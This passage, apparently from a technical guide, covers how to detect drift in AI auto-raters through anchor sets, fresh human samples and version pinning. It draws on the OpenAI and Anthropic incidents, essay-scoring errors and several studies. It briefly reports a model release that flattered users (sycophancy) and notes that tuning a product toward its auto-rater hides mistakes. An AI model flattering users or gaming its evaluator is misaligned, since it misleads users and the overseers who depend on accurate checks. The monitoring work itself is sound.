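The tests did not cover this product drift. Some of the offline evaluations may have used auto-raters, but OpenAI doesn't blame one or suggest that any grader had become less accurate. An auto-rater that graded chat quality or mathematics perfectly could still have missed the problem, because nobody had asked it about sycophancy.

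The human evidence was also mixed, since users in the A/B tests liked the new version while the experts had doubts. The incident is therefore a good reason to take careful expert readers seriously, but a much weaker reason to collect more human reactions.

OpenAI later changed its standard for releases, saying it would treat problems of personality and behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also acknowledged that many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. The company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the change only resembles criteria drift. The new launch rule also came after the failure, so it can't explain why the tests missed the sycophancy.

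### Anthropic's degraded responses

Between August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces this to three separate bugs in the systems that run the models.

The first began on August 5, when the routing software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. The second began on August 25 and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third came from a software change made the same day, which exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. The fault sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word when generating text.

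The routing bug shows how an average can hide a problem. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if every affected answer had failed, a 90% pass rate would have fallen by only 0.7 points. On August 29, a routine change in how traffic was distributed made the bug much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests.

The problem affected users more unevenly than these percentages suggest. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages were then likely to go there too. Some people therefore had repeated problems while others noticed nothing, so their reports seemed to contradict each other.

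Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its usual checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. The evaluations did not capture what users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules, which limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't reported, slowed the search for examples.

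The bugs made the product worse, but the evaluations were not sensitive enough to detect the decline. Anthropic does not attribute the delay in noticing to an auto-rater, so this is not a documented case of judge drift. But a team that used Sonnet 4 as its auto-rater that August could have received some degraded verdicts without changing anything in its own setup.

Similar problems occurred in the spring of 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes to the company's products affected different groups of users at different times. Anthropic's evaluations again did not reproduce the problems at first, and users' reports led to the fixes. One of the changes, an instruction to keep answers short, had gone through several weeks of internal testing without any sign of harm. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed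 a 3% drop that the first tests had been too narrow to detect.

In another of the three changes, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because its tests showed slightly less intelligence in exchange for much shorter waits. Users said they preferred the more intelligent default, and the company reversed the decision. The tests had detected the loss of quality, but Anthropic gave that loss less weight than its users did.

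### Essay scores in Massachusetts and Texas

Massachusetts uses software to score essays in its school tests, the MCAS. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com article, reports that about 1,400 of 750,000 essays received incorrect scores. A teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some students' scores did not match their essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent in the district, found that one score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. A third essay had received zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

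The district caught the errors during the state's annual period for schools to challenge preliminary results. The testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated and had the affected essays rescored, and the problem was fixed by early August.

Massachusetts already had a routine human check. *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a page from the state's education department, explains that people first score thousands of essays, which the contractor uses to set up and test the software. In grades 3 to 8, a trained person then also scores 10% of the essays. In grade 10, both a person and the software score every essay.

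The errors were so rare that a 10% check might not have revealed the problem. A random tenth of all 750,000 essays would have included about 140 of the faulty scores among 75,000. Even if the human scorer had disagreed with every one of them, the overall rate of disagreement would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points. A rule that flagged every large gap between the two scores would have had a much better chance of catching a zero that should have been a six. Neither account mentions whether the state had such a rule or what the human check found.

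The automated scoring process was therefore at fault, but it is unclear what failed. The department described the cause only as a temporary "technical issue", which could mean anything from a fault in the scoring model to an essay that reached it incomplete. It is also unclear whether the software is a language model of the kind used as an auto-rater. Nobody has published accuracy figures from before and during the fault, so it would be hard to justify citing the incident as a measured case of judge drift.

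A grader's accuracy is hard to judge from complaints, as a case in Texas shows. The state uses a scoring program that officials say is different from generative AI. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports that schools asked the state to rescore 64,489 written answers on its reading tests in spring 2026, up from 21,620 a year earlier. The state raised more than 13,300 scores, about twice as many as the year before.

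Requests grew faster than corrections, so the share of requests that led to a higher score fell from roughly 31% to 21%. These figures therefore don't necessarily mean the grader was getting worse. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the rise in requests to greater awareness of the process.

Computers gave the original score in 58% of the corrected cases and people in the other 42%. These figures don't show which makes more mistakes, because the schools chose which answers to challenge. Schools also have little reason to challenge a score that is too high, so their requests mostly uncover grading that is too harsh.

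## Changes in the auto-rater, and fixed human-labelled items that reveal them

The kettle seller's auto-rater can change when the provider updates or withdraws the model behind it, or when the seller's engineers edit the grading prompt.

### Updates and retirements

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations*, and requests to the model fail after retirement. On September 30, 2026, it told developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on November 30, 14 months after the date in the model's name. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but it may give as little as two weeks for previews. In October 2026, however, it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and for GPT-4.1, which its evaluation guide names as a strong judge.

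A team that has to move its auto-rater to a new model may have to change its settings too. Claude models from version 4.7 on reject any non-default temperature, so a team that had set the temperature to zero for steadier grades has to drop that setting when it migrates.

A new version of an auto-rater can grade very differently from the old one. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had old and new models review the same submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave 62% of 183 randomly drawn papers a rating on the "accept" side, while Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave 10% such a rating. Ninety-five papers lost their accept-side rating and none gained one. Human reviewers gave accept-side ratings in about 24% of all their initial reviews, so the older version was probably too generous and the newer one too strict.

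On a smaller sample, telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted widened the gap between the two versions from 68 points to 79. Part of the gap came from what the models noticed. After a rewrite that kept only the technical points, Opus 5.5's reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6.

The two versions agreed much better on which papers were stronger, with a correlation of 0.73 between their rankings of 57 papers. When Guo let each version accept its own top 30%, they agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 based on their raw ratings. A team that changes models may therefore be able to keep its ranking of outputs, but it needs to set a new pass mark.

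Of eleven steps between consecutive model generations, six lowered the share of accepted papers by 25 to 71 percentage points, and the other five changed it by at most 12. These figures come from a preprint by one independent researcher. It is too early to tell which version better predicts the conference's decisions, because ICLR announces them on December 16, 2026. The results do show that the same pass rate can mean quite different things under consecutive versions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) treats this as a problem of measurement validity.

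### Edits to the grading prompt

*Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a study Yuchen Zhu of Shanghai University prepared for a 2026 ICLR workshop, gives an extreme example of a prompt edit changing an auto-rater's scores. ChatGPT graded the same eight saved outputs from Gemini under three versions of a grading prompt. The average score was 0 out of 10 under the first version, 8 under the second and 10 under the third. ChatGPT judged that all eight outputs lacked a required three-section structure under the first version, but found that structure in all eight under the other two.

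Eight outputs are too few to show how often this happens, but the change was larger than the effect of a real fall in quality in the same study. When Zhu gave the systems being graded less explicit format instructions, their average score fell from 7.69 to 2.75 with the grading prompt unchanged. A team that edited both prompts in the same week could easily misread its chart.

Ordinary rewording usually has a smaller effect. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that minor changes, such as removing an instruction to start from full marks, can shift a judge's alignment by 1 to 5 percentage points. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a reworded prompt changed about 30% of scores by one point, but overall agreement with people stayed largely the same. These changes still matter if each score decides whether a reply reaches a customer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two prompts with the same meaning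 produced different majority verdicts on several of ten questions, even though each judge graded every question 20 times with each prompt.

Teams usually edit a grading prompt for a good reason, such as to correct a known mistake. *PromptOps* (2026) warns that an edit that fixes known failures can cause new ones on cases the judge used to handle well. If the seller's engineers add a sentence about wrong refund dates, they should therefore also test the new prompt on replies about broken parts and late deliveries.

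### Pinning a version and comparing before a switch

Version pinning means requesting one dated release of a model, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", instead of a general name that the provider can point to a newer release. A team can also pin its grading prompt by giving every edit a version number and storing that number with each score. Zhu recommends pinning both and never averaging scores from different prompt versions. This takes little effort and at least ensures that the team knows about its own changes.

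Pinning does not make an auto-rater perfectly repeatable. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested four models on Google's cloud platform with the version fixed and the temperature set to zero. When each model judged the same comparisons ten times, between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the model and the benchmark. Most of this variation averaged out. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put the same models at the top of each leaderboard in all ten runs. Monitoring for drift still has to allow for this random variation, which is not itself drift. Ayyagari had also planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older version, but the platform withdrew the older one during the study.

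Some evidence suggests that a pinned model can also change systematically. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared answers from one pinned model in June and August. One measure of bias halved, while a related one stayed exactly the same. The paper concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because customers cannot control the software the provider uses to run the model.

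*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect that appeared in all eight runs with a dated GPT-4o release in May but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. That seems too confident, since eight exact zeros could also come from a fault in the experiment's software. OpenAI has not confirmed an update, and the paper treats the result as a single documented case.

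A team that knows a change is coming can run the old and new auto-raters side by side. OpenAI advises developers to send representative requests to both models and compare the results before switching. For an auto-rater, the best test set is replies that people have already labelled, because the team can then compare the two auto-raters' sensitivity and specificity.

A team that can't label many replies can label only those on which the two auto-raters disagree. Suppose the seller's two auto-raters grade last month's 1,000 replies and differ on 60 of them. The supervisors label those 60 and side with the new auto-rater on 45 and the old one on 15, so the new one is right on 30 more replies. The other 940 replies can't affect this difference, because the auto-raters are either both right or both wrong on each. This method shows which auto-rater is better but not how accurate either is, because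 both may have made the same mistakes on some of the 940.

The team has to make the comparison while the old model still works, and Anthropic's policy may leave only 60 days for this. If an update is unannounced, the team can't run the two versions together, so it needs something from before the update to compare with.

### What an anchor set shows

An anchor set, a fixed set of human-labelled items, can reveal changes in the auto-rater. In an earlier example, the seller's support agent got worse while its auto-rater became more lenient, and the pass rate stayed at 76%. Suppose the seller had set aside 200 labelled replies before either change, 160 of them good and 40 bad. At the error rates from that example, the original auto-rater passes 144 of the good replies and 8 of the bad ones, or 76% of the set. The more lenient one passes 152 of the good replies and about 13 of the bad ones, or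 82%.

The pass rate on new replies has not changed, but the pass rate on the anchors has risen by six points. The anchors are the same 200 replies as before, so the agent's decline cannot have affected them, and something in the auto-rater must have changed.

In *Who Drifted*, a preprint from June 2026, Yitao Li turns this idea into an automatic alarm. The method takes five steps.

Before monitoring starts, people score a fixed set of outputs, called anchors, on each rubric, and the team converts the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The labels do not change after that, and the team keeps the anchors out of the data it uses to set up its other monitoring.

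At a fixed rate, such as once for every five new outputs, the software picks an anchor at random and has the current auto-rater score it again. The same anchor can be picked many times.

**The gap to the human label.** The software subtracts the human score *h* from the auto-rater's score *y*. The difference can run from −1 to 1, so the software rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

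If the auto-rater gives 0.75 and the human score is 0.50, the raw gap is 0.25 and *g* is 0.625. The baseline, *q*, is the average of *g* over all the anchors when monitoring begins. A baseline of 0.5 means no average gap, and an auto-rater that is always a little generous has a higher baseline. The method tests only for movement away from the baseline, so *q* does not have to be 0.5.

An alarm therefore means that the auto-rater has changed, possibly for the better. An auto-rater that used to be too harsh and now matches people exactly would still set it off. The human labels cancel out when the software compares the average gap with the baseline, so a team could detect the same shift by comparing new scores on the anchors with old ones. The team needs the labels to tell whether the new scores are closer to human judgement or further away.

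**The betting process.** Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, before each re-scoring, that the gap will be above the baseline. Each result multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(g − q)

where λ is the size of the bet. The gambler may choose λ from past results but not from the coming one, and a cap ensures that the money never falls below zero. If the auto-rater has not changed, the average gap equals the baseline, so every bet is fair and the gambler expects neither to gain nor to lose. If the auto-rater has become more generous, the bets tend to win and the money grows. A second gambler bets that the gap will be below the baseline, to catch an auto-rater that has become harsher.

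A rule combines the anchor alarm with the alarm from a main monitor, which tracks new outputs. A cheap model grades all of these outputs, and the stronger auto-rater grades a sample. The main monitor raises an alarm when scores fall on any rubric within any topic. The rule then checks whether the anchors also raise an alarm within a number of further items, called the guard window.

| Main monitor | Anchor monitor | Verdict |
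|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | None |
| No alarm | Alarm | Judge |
| Alarm | Alarm earlier, or within the guard window | Judge |
| Alarm | No alarm, or one after the guard window | System |

"Judge" means the auto-rater changed, and "system" means the product got worse. The waiting period is necessary because a harsher auto-rater also lowers the scores on new outputs, which can trigger the main monitor before the human-labelled anchors provide enough evidence.

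### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

A team might prefer to check the average gap with an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. If nothing has changed, a single test on a sample of a size fixed in advance has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm. But a monitor tests again whenever new data arrive, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. With 14 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is above half.

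Successive tests on a rolling window, which keeps only the latest results, are not independent, because each window overlaps with the one before. The chance of a false alarm therefore grows more slowly than it would with independent tests, but it keeps growing. Li ran a rolling test on simulated streams of 1,200 outputs, re-scoring an anchor after every fifth output. When the auto-rater had not changed, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from the other. When the auto-rater did change, the test raised its alarm before the change in 16 of 60 streams from the first dataset and 10 of 60 from the second.

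The betting process avoids this problem because its limit on false alarms covers the whole period. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching $100, no matter how long the gambler plays or how often anybody checks the balance. Li's method raised a false alarm in 2 of the 60 streams where nothing changed for each dataset.

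### How long an alarm takes

Suppose a team uses five rubrics and accepts a 10% chance of ever getting a false alarm from the anchors. Each rubric needs two gamblers, one for each direction, which makes ten. If each has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, the total is at most 10%. The alarm should therefore sound when any gambler reaches

(2 × 5) / 0.10 = 100

times the starting money.

Suppose the auto-rater becomes more generous by 0.10 on one rubric, which rescaling halves to 0.05. With a bet of 1 and no random variation, each re-scoring multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05, so the total passes $100 at the 95th re-scoring. If one anchor is re-scored for every five new outputs, the alarm sounds after about 475 outputs.

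Larger bets shorten the wait. With a bet of 2, roughly the most the method allows when the baseline is near 0.5, each re-scoring would multiply the money by 1.10, and the alarm would sound after only 49 re-scorings. Random variation makes the wait longer, because some anchors produce losing bets even after a real change.

A busy service may produce 475 outputs in a few minutes, so its team could re-score far fewer than one anchor per five outputs and still notice a change within a day. A company that handles 50 support cases a day would need nine or ten days to reach 475, so it would do better to re-score anchors on a schedule that doesn't depend on the number of outputs.

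### Li's experiments

Li tested the method on public datasets with human scores. HelpSteer2 supplied 1,498 chatbot answers scored on five rubrics, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and TL;DR supplied 1,498 summaries scored on four. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the auto-rater and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the cheap grader. The models scored every item once. A simulation then replayed the stored scores in random order as streams of 1,200 items, with 60 streams per setting and any change starting at item 300.

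The evidence comes from a single-author preprint that used simulated streams, not a live product. Li calls one of the changes a "silent version bump", but produced it by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a named model from a different product line. A real unannounced update might be smaller or affect the scores differently.

The new model's average scores were slightly higher, by 0.02 to 0.07 on four of the five HelpSteer2 rubrics and by 0.03 to 0.07 on all four TL;DR rubrics. Whether the anchors revealed this change depended on how many there were and how often the software used them.

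| Anchors | Re-scoring rate | Detected, HelpSteer2 | Detected, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 per 20 items | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | 1 per 8 items | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | 1 per 5 items | 100% | 83% |

With the largest set, the typical delay was about 500 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR. A stricter count elsewhere in the paper gives 97% for HelpSteer2, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change.

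The weak result in the first row may be due more to the short streams than to the small number of anchors. With one re-scoring per 20 items, only 45 re-scorings took place after the change. Detecting a shift of 0.07 would take about 70, even with a bet of 2 and no random variation. The number of anchors and the re-scoring rate vary together in the table, so it doesn't show how well 50 anchors would do with more frequent re-scoring. This matters to a small team because it could re-score more often with only more model calls and without the human labels that extra anchors need.

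Li's other real change kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave it a stricter prompt, with instructions to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Average scores fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on four of the HelpSteer2 rubrics and by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR. This was a harder test of the verdict, because lower scores on new outputs can be mistaken for a decline in the product. The more generous model could not have caused that mistake, because the main monitor reacts only to falling scores.

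With 200 anchors, a rate of one per five and a guard window of 50 items, the rule wrongly returned "system" in 29 of 120 HelpSteer2 streams. Widening the window to 150 items reduced this to 18, and widening it to 300 reduced it to 10. On TL;DR, where the stricter prompt had a larger effect that showed up sooner on the anchors, the figures were 5, 1 and 0. Seven of the ten HelpSteer2 errors that remained with the widest window came from the half of the streams in which the product had also got worse. In those seven, the verdict was right about the product but missed the change in the auto-rater.

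Too few anchors can be worse than none if the team trusts the verdict. Li also artificially lowered the auto-rater's scores by 0.25 and used only 50 anchors, re-scored once per 20 items, with a guard window of 50. In streams where only the auto-rater had changed, the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 cases on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR, because the main monitor detected the drop first.

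The paper proves that, when only the product gets worse, the rule returns "judge" at most 10% of the time. Its conclusion instead claims a guarantee that the method will rarely blame the product for a change in the auto-rater. The proof does not limit how often a change in the auto-rater leads to the verdict "system", and the figures of 48 and 58 out of 60 show how often that can happen. A team that receives the verdict "system" should therefore look at some of the outputs before it rolls back a release.

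The method was less reliable at finding real declines in the product. With 200 anchors, it correctly returned "system" in 41 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 56 of 60 TL;DR streams. It returned "none" in most of the others.

The full setup cost about 64% as much as having the stronger auto-rater grade every output. The cheap grader accounted for 12.5 percentage points of that, the main monitor's sample for 30, and the anchors for 20. A cheaper version cost 21% as much but missed most declines in the product. These figures cover only model calls. At the paper's price of $0.00156 per call, re-scoring a thousand anchors costs $1.56, so most teams will spend far more on the human labels.

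Replaying stored scores also made the task a little easier than it would be in practice. In the simulation, an unchanged auto-rater always gave an anchor the same score, so Li could calculate the baseline exactly. Ayyagari found that a real auto-rater can change its verdict when nothing else has changed. A baseline from a single pass over the anchors would then be slightly wrong, and over a long period even a small error could push the false-alarm rate above the promised 10%. Scoring all the anchors several times at the start would reduce this risk.

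### Changes the anchors can miss

The alarm uses averages, so it can miss changes that cancel out. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average correctness score on HelpSteer2 moved by only 0.008, but the two models gave the same score to just 70% of the answers. If the seller's auto-rater began to pass ten more bad anchors and fail ten more good ones, the average gap would stay the same, although 20 more verdicts would be wrong. The seller could catch this by running one alarm on the anchors that people had passed and another on those they had failed.

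A change confined to one topic is hard to detect for a similar reason. Suppose 5% of the seller's anchors are in Spanish, and the auto-rater's scores for Spanish replies rise by 0.40 while its other scores stay the same. The average over all anchors then rises by only 0.02. With a bet of 1 and no random variation, the alarm would need 463 re-scorings, or about 2,300 outputs. If the change lowered the Spanish scores instead, the main monitor, which checks topics separately, could raise its alarm first, and the rule would attribute the drop to the product.

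Separate alarms for each language would help. The threshold would rise from 100 to 200, because there would be twice as many gamblers. But the Spanish alarm would sound after only 30 re-scorings of Spanish anchors, or about 300 outputs if half of all re-scorings were in Spanish. The seller would have to label more Spanish anchors than the ten it has now, and more anchors for every further group it wanted to monitor. Li avoided this extra labelling by assuming that changes in an auto-rater usually affect all topics.

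Stale labels cause a different kind of failure. When the seller's supervisors adopted their new rule about second cracked kettles, the auto-rater's scores on the anchors stayed the same, so the alarm would not sound. If the engineers then added the rule to the rubric, the auto-rater would agree with the supervisors again, but the alarm might sound because the new grades would differ from the old labels.

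Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time and calculating a new baseline. The seller should also do this whenever it deliberately changes the rubric. Whether the supervisors' standard has changed has to be checked with the supervisors themselves, because the anchors cannot be used to detect it.

The method has also been tried only on short streams, with 300 items before the change. The gambler bases each bet on the average of past results, so after a year without a shift, a new one would probably take longer to affect the size of the bets. Restarting the process at intervals would solve this, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so the team would have to divide its 10% false-alarm limit among the runs.

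The anchors also reveal only part of the problem when the product and the auto-rater change together. If both alarms sound within the guard window, the rule returns "judge", because a changed auto-rater makes the main monitor's evidence unreliable. Li counts this verdict as correct even when the product has also got worse. In the seller's case, the agent's decline and the auto-rater's leniency cancelled out, so the main monitor might never raise an alarm. The anchors would show that the auto-rater had become more lenient, and the seller might fix that and stop investigating. The supervisors would have to grade some recent replies themselves to find out that the agent was now getting 30% of its replies wrong instead of 20%.

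## Changes in what is graded, and fresh human samples that reveal them

Grading recent replies would also show the seller whether its auto-rater had become less accurate without changing. An auto-rater's error rates are averages over the replies it receives, and those replies change whenever the customers, the products or the support agent's model change.

### How an unchanged auto-rater loses accuracy

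Suppose the support agent gets 200 of every 1,000 replies wrong. In 160 of them the refund date conflicts with the policy the agent looked up, and the auto-rater catches 152 of these, or 95%. In the other 40, the customer bought a refurbished kettle but the agent looked up the policy for new ones. These replies match the policy the agent looked up, so the auto-rater catches only 8 of them, or 20%. Altogether it catches 160 of the 200, which is a specificity of 80%.

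Then the seller runs a big sale of refurbished kettles, and the proportions reverse. The auto-rater catches 38 of 40 wrong dates and 32 of 160 wrong policies, so its specificity drops to 35%. It now passes 130 bad replies instead of 40. If it still passes 90% of the 800 good replies, the pass rate on the seller's chart rises from 76% to 85%.

The anchor set does not reveal the change. Its 40 bad replies still consist of 32 with wrong dates and 8 with wrong policies, and the auto-rater still catches about 32 of them. *Who Drifted* includes a proof that a change in the incoming outputs cannot affect the anchor scores, so a team needs another way to detect changes in the traffic.

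A better model behind the support agent can have a similar effect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by the weak Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3 32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the gap is not simply due to the stronger model failing on different problems.

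This is probably because weak models make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while a strong model more often makes one early mistake and then reasons consistently from it, so the solution looks sound.

By these figures, the judge missed 83% of the stronger model's wrong solutions, compared with 32% of the weaker model's. The stronger model would have to make about 2.6 times fewer mistakes than the weaker one to have the same number go undetected. When a team upgrades its product and the pass rate rises, some of the rise therefore probably comes from mistakes that the auto-rater no longer catches. Tuning the product to score well with the auto-rater can speed this up.

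Harder questions cause judges to make the opposite mistake and reject correct solutions. The judges in this study often worked out their own answer to compare with the one they were grading. On hard problems, they frequently got their own answer wrong and then rejected a correct one. Errors in the judge's own answer appeared in 39% of the wrongful rejections on these problems.

The models in this study are now old, and the tasks all had definite answers, unlike many refund requests. But Zhou and colleagues also found the pattern with models that reason at length and with different grading prompts. A newer auto-rater would probably catch more of Qwen3 32B's mistakes, although the seller's support agent may also run on a newer model by then.

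### Judges trained on older answers

Some teams fine-tune an auto-rater, which means training a model further on examples of good grading. A small fine-tuned model can grade as well as a much larger one that is only given a prompt, but its training examples come from the systems that existed when it was trained. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (ICLR 2026), Singh, Xu and colleagues measured how well these auto-raters handle newer answers, older answers and unfamiliar questions.

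The main experiments used DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 difficult mathematics problems. The answers came from an older, weaker group of models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems on a single attempt, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test item paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one. The judge saw each pair in both orders and scored a point only if it chose correctly both times, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

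The team fine-tuned three models as judges, using judgments written by GPT-4o. One method trained the models to imitate GPT-4o's correct judgments. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trained them to prefer its correct judgments to its incorrect ones. A third combined the two and gave the highest scores overall. The table shows the combined method's results on questions the judges had not seen in training.

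| Judge | Trained on older answers, tested on older | Trained on older, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% | 57.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 58.8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% | 68.5% |

Across all nine combinations of model and method, judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Singh and colleagues present this as a failure to generalise to newer models, but the same three models also did worse on the newer answers before any fine-tuning. Their average drop was 3.5 points, almost the same as the 3.6 points for the fine-tuned judges. Most of the drop may therefore have occurred because the newer answers were harder to judge, as the results of Zhou and colleagues would suggest.

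The effect of retraining is better evidence that the training data had become outdated. When grading newer answers, judges trained on newer answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher than those trained on older ones, or about 4 points on average. Both sets of training data covered the same questions, so the difference came from the answers. On older answers, the retrained judges scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the judges trained on those answers, so a team that retrains its judge for a new product model can usually keep using it on the old one.

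Full retraining is expensive, so the team also tried giving the old judges a shorter round of extra training on newer answers. The paper concludes that this removes most of the advantage of full retraining, but its accuracy table does not support this. On newer answers, the updated judges were 37%, 55% and 66% accurate, compared with 41%, 59% and 70% for the fully retrained ones. The paper's chart seems to show the updated judges' improvement over the old ones, though the text describes it as the remaining gap to the retrained ones. For two of the three judges, the improvement was less than one point.

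Unfamiliar questions caused larger losses than newer answers did. The team tested each judge on new answers to questions from its training data and on answers to questions it had never seen. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judge did worse on the unseen questions, by up to 10.2 points. The unseen questions were not much harder, since the models' scores on the two sets differed by less than two points before fine-tuning. The judges had evidently learned something about particular questions that did not help them with others.

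The losses were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 14 subjects, where the judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on newer answers and 1.2 to 4.5 on unseen questions. Because the losses depend heavily on the task, a team can't use these figures to predict how fast its own auto-rater will lose accuracy, and has to measure the losses on its own outputs.

### What a fresh sample adds

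A fresh human sample is a set of recent outputs, drawn at intervals, that people label. Suppose the seller's supervisors label 300 replies after the refurbished-kettle sale and fail 60, of which the auto-rater caught 21. Its specificity is then 35%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 48%. Even a sample this small shows that the auto-rater no longer catches 80% of bad replies.

Since the auto-rater's scores on the anchors are steady, either the replies or the supervisors' standard must have changed. To check their standard, the supervisors can regrade some old replies without looking at their earlier labels.

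Reading the missed replies should also reveal the cause. Most of them here involve refurbished kettles, and the remedy is to give the auto-rater the order details so it can identify which policy applies.

### How Netflix built and checks its auto-raters

Netflix's August 2026 paper describes in unusual detail how a company uses fresh samples. Netflix started with about 900 labelled messages from three sources. Writing experts wrote some to include particular faults. A language model wrote others that were close to the line between pass and fail, and human raters labelled those. The rest came from the system that generates the recommendation messages. Raters also wrote down their reasons whenever they failed a message.

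Netflix used those written reasons to tune its rubrics. Every message must meet three criteria, and each criterion has its own auto-rater. In each round of tuning, the auto-rater grades the labelled messages and gives its reasons. When the auto-rater and the human rater both fail a message, a second auto-rater checks whether they failed it for the same reason. Another language model then rewrites the rubric based on the wrong verdicts and the messages that were correctly failed for the wrong reason. After several rounds, the team keeps the rubric that scored best on messages set aside for validation.

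The auto-rater's reasons for rejecting a message matter because the generating model uses them to rewrite it. If a message wrongly implies that two films have the same tone, and the auto-rater rejects it for being too long, the generating model will shorten the message but keep the false comparison.

Kong and colleagues compared this method with an otherwise identical one that used only the pass or fail labels, running both eight times on different splits of the data. On the first criterion, using the reasons improved specificity more, but the auto-rater also rejected more good messages. On the second, the starting rubric was already close to its ceiling, and the methods did equally well. On the third, the method that used reasons improved the rubric. The label-only method made it worse in every round, so the team ended up with roughly the rubric it started with.

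These results support asking raters for reasons. However, the paper reports only improvements over the starting rubric, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the finished auto-raters are. The second auto-rater, which compares the reasons, belongs to the same model family as the first, so the two may share some errors. Human raters agreed with it on 98.6% of 300 pairs of reasons, but comparing two short reasons is easier than grading a message.

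Netflix samples about 300 messages a week, drawing separately from those that passed at the first attempt, those that passed after a rewrite, and those that the system dropped. It favours titles recently added to the catalogue, where it expects drift to appear first. The sample must include dropped messages because people who labelled only the messages that viewers see would never find the good ones that the auto-raters had wrongly rejected.

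But this kind of sampling, called stratified sampling, can give a misleading specificity unless the team adjusts for it. Suppose an auto-rater passes 9,000 messages and drops 1,000, and people would fail 2% of the passed messages and 80% of the dropped ones. There are 980 bad messages, and the auto-rater caught 800 of them, so its specificity is 82%. If a team labels 150 messages from each group, it will find about 3 bad ones among those passed and 120 among those dropped. A simple count gives a specificity of 120 out of 123, or 98%.

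The team can correct this by weighting each passed message by 60 and each dropped one by about 6.7, the number of messages each represents. The formulas in the Netflix paper count every message equally. Weekly results are still comparable because Netflix keeps the sampling proportions fixed, but they would not describe the auto-raters' accuracy on all messages.

After the weekly check, Netflix adds the new labels to the pool it uses for tuning. The following week's sample is a clean test of any rubric tuned on that pool, because nobody has used those messages before. If an auto-rater falls too far below the human raters, an alert starts a new round of tuning. A person must approve the new rubric before it goes live, and the team keeps the old one in case it needs to switch back.

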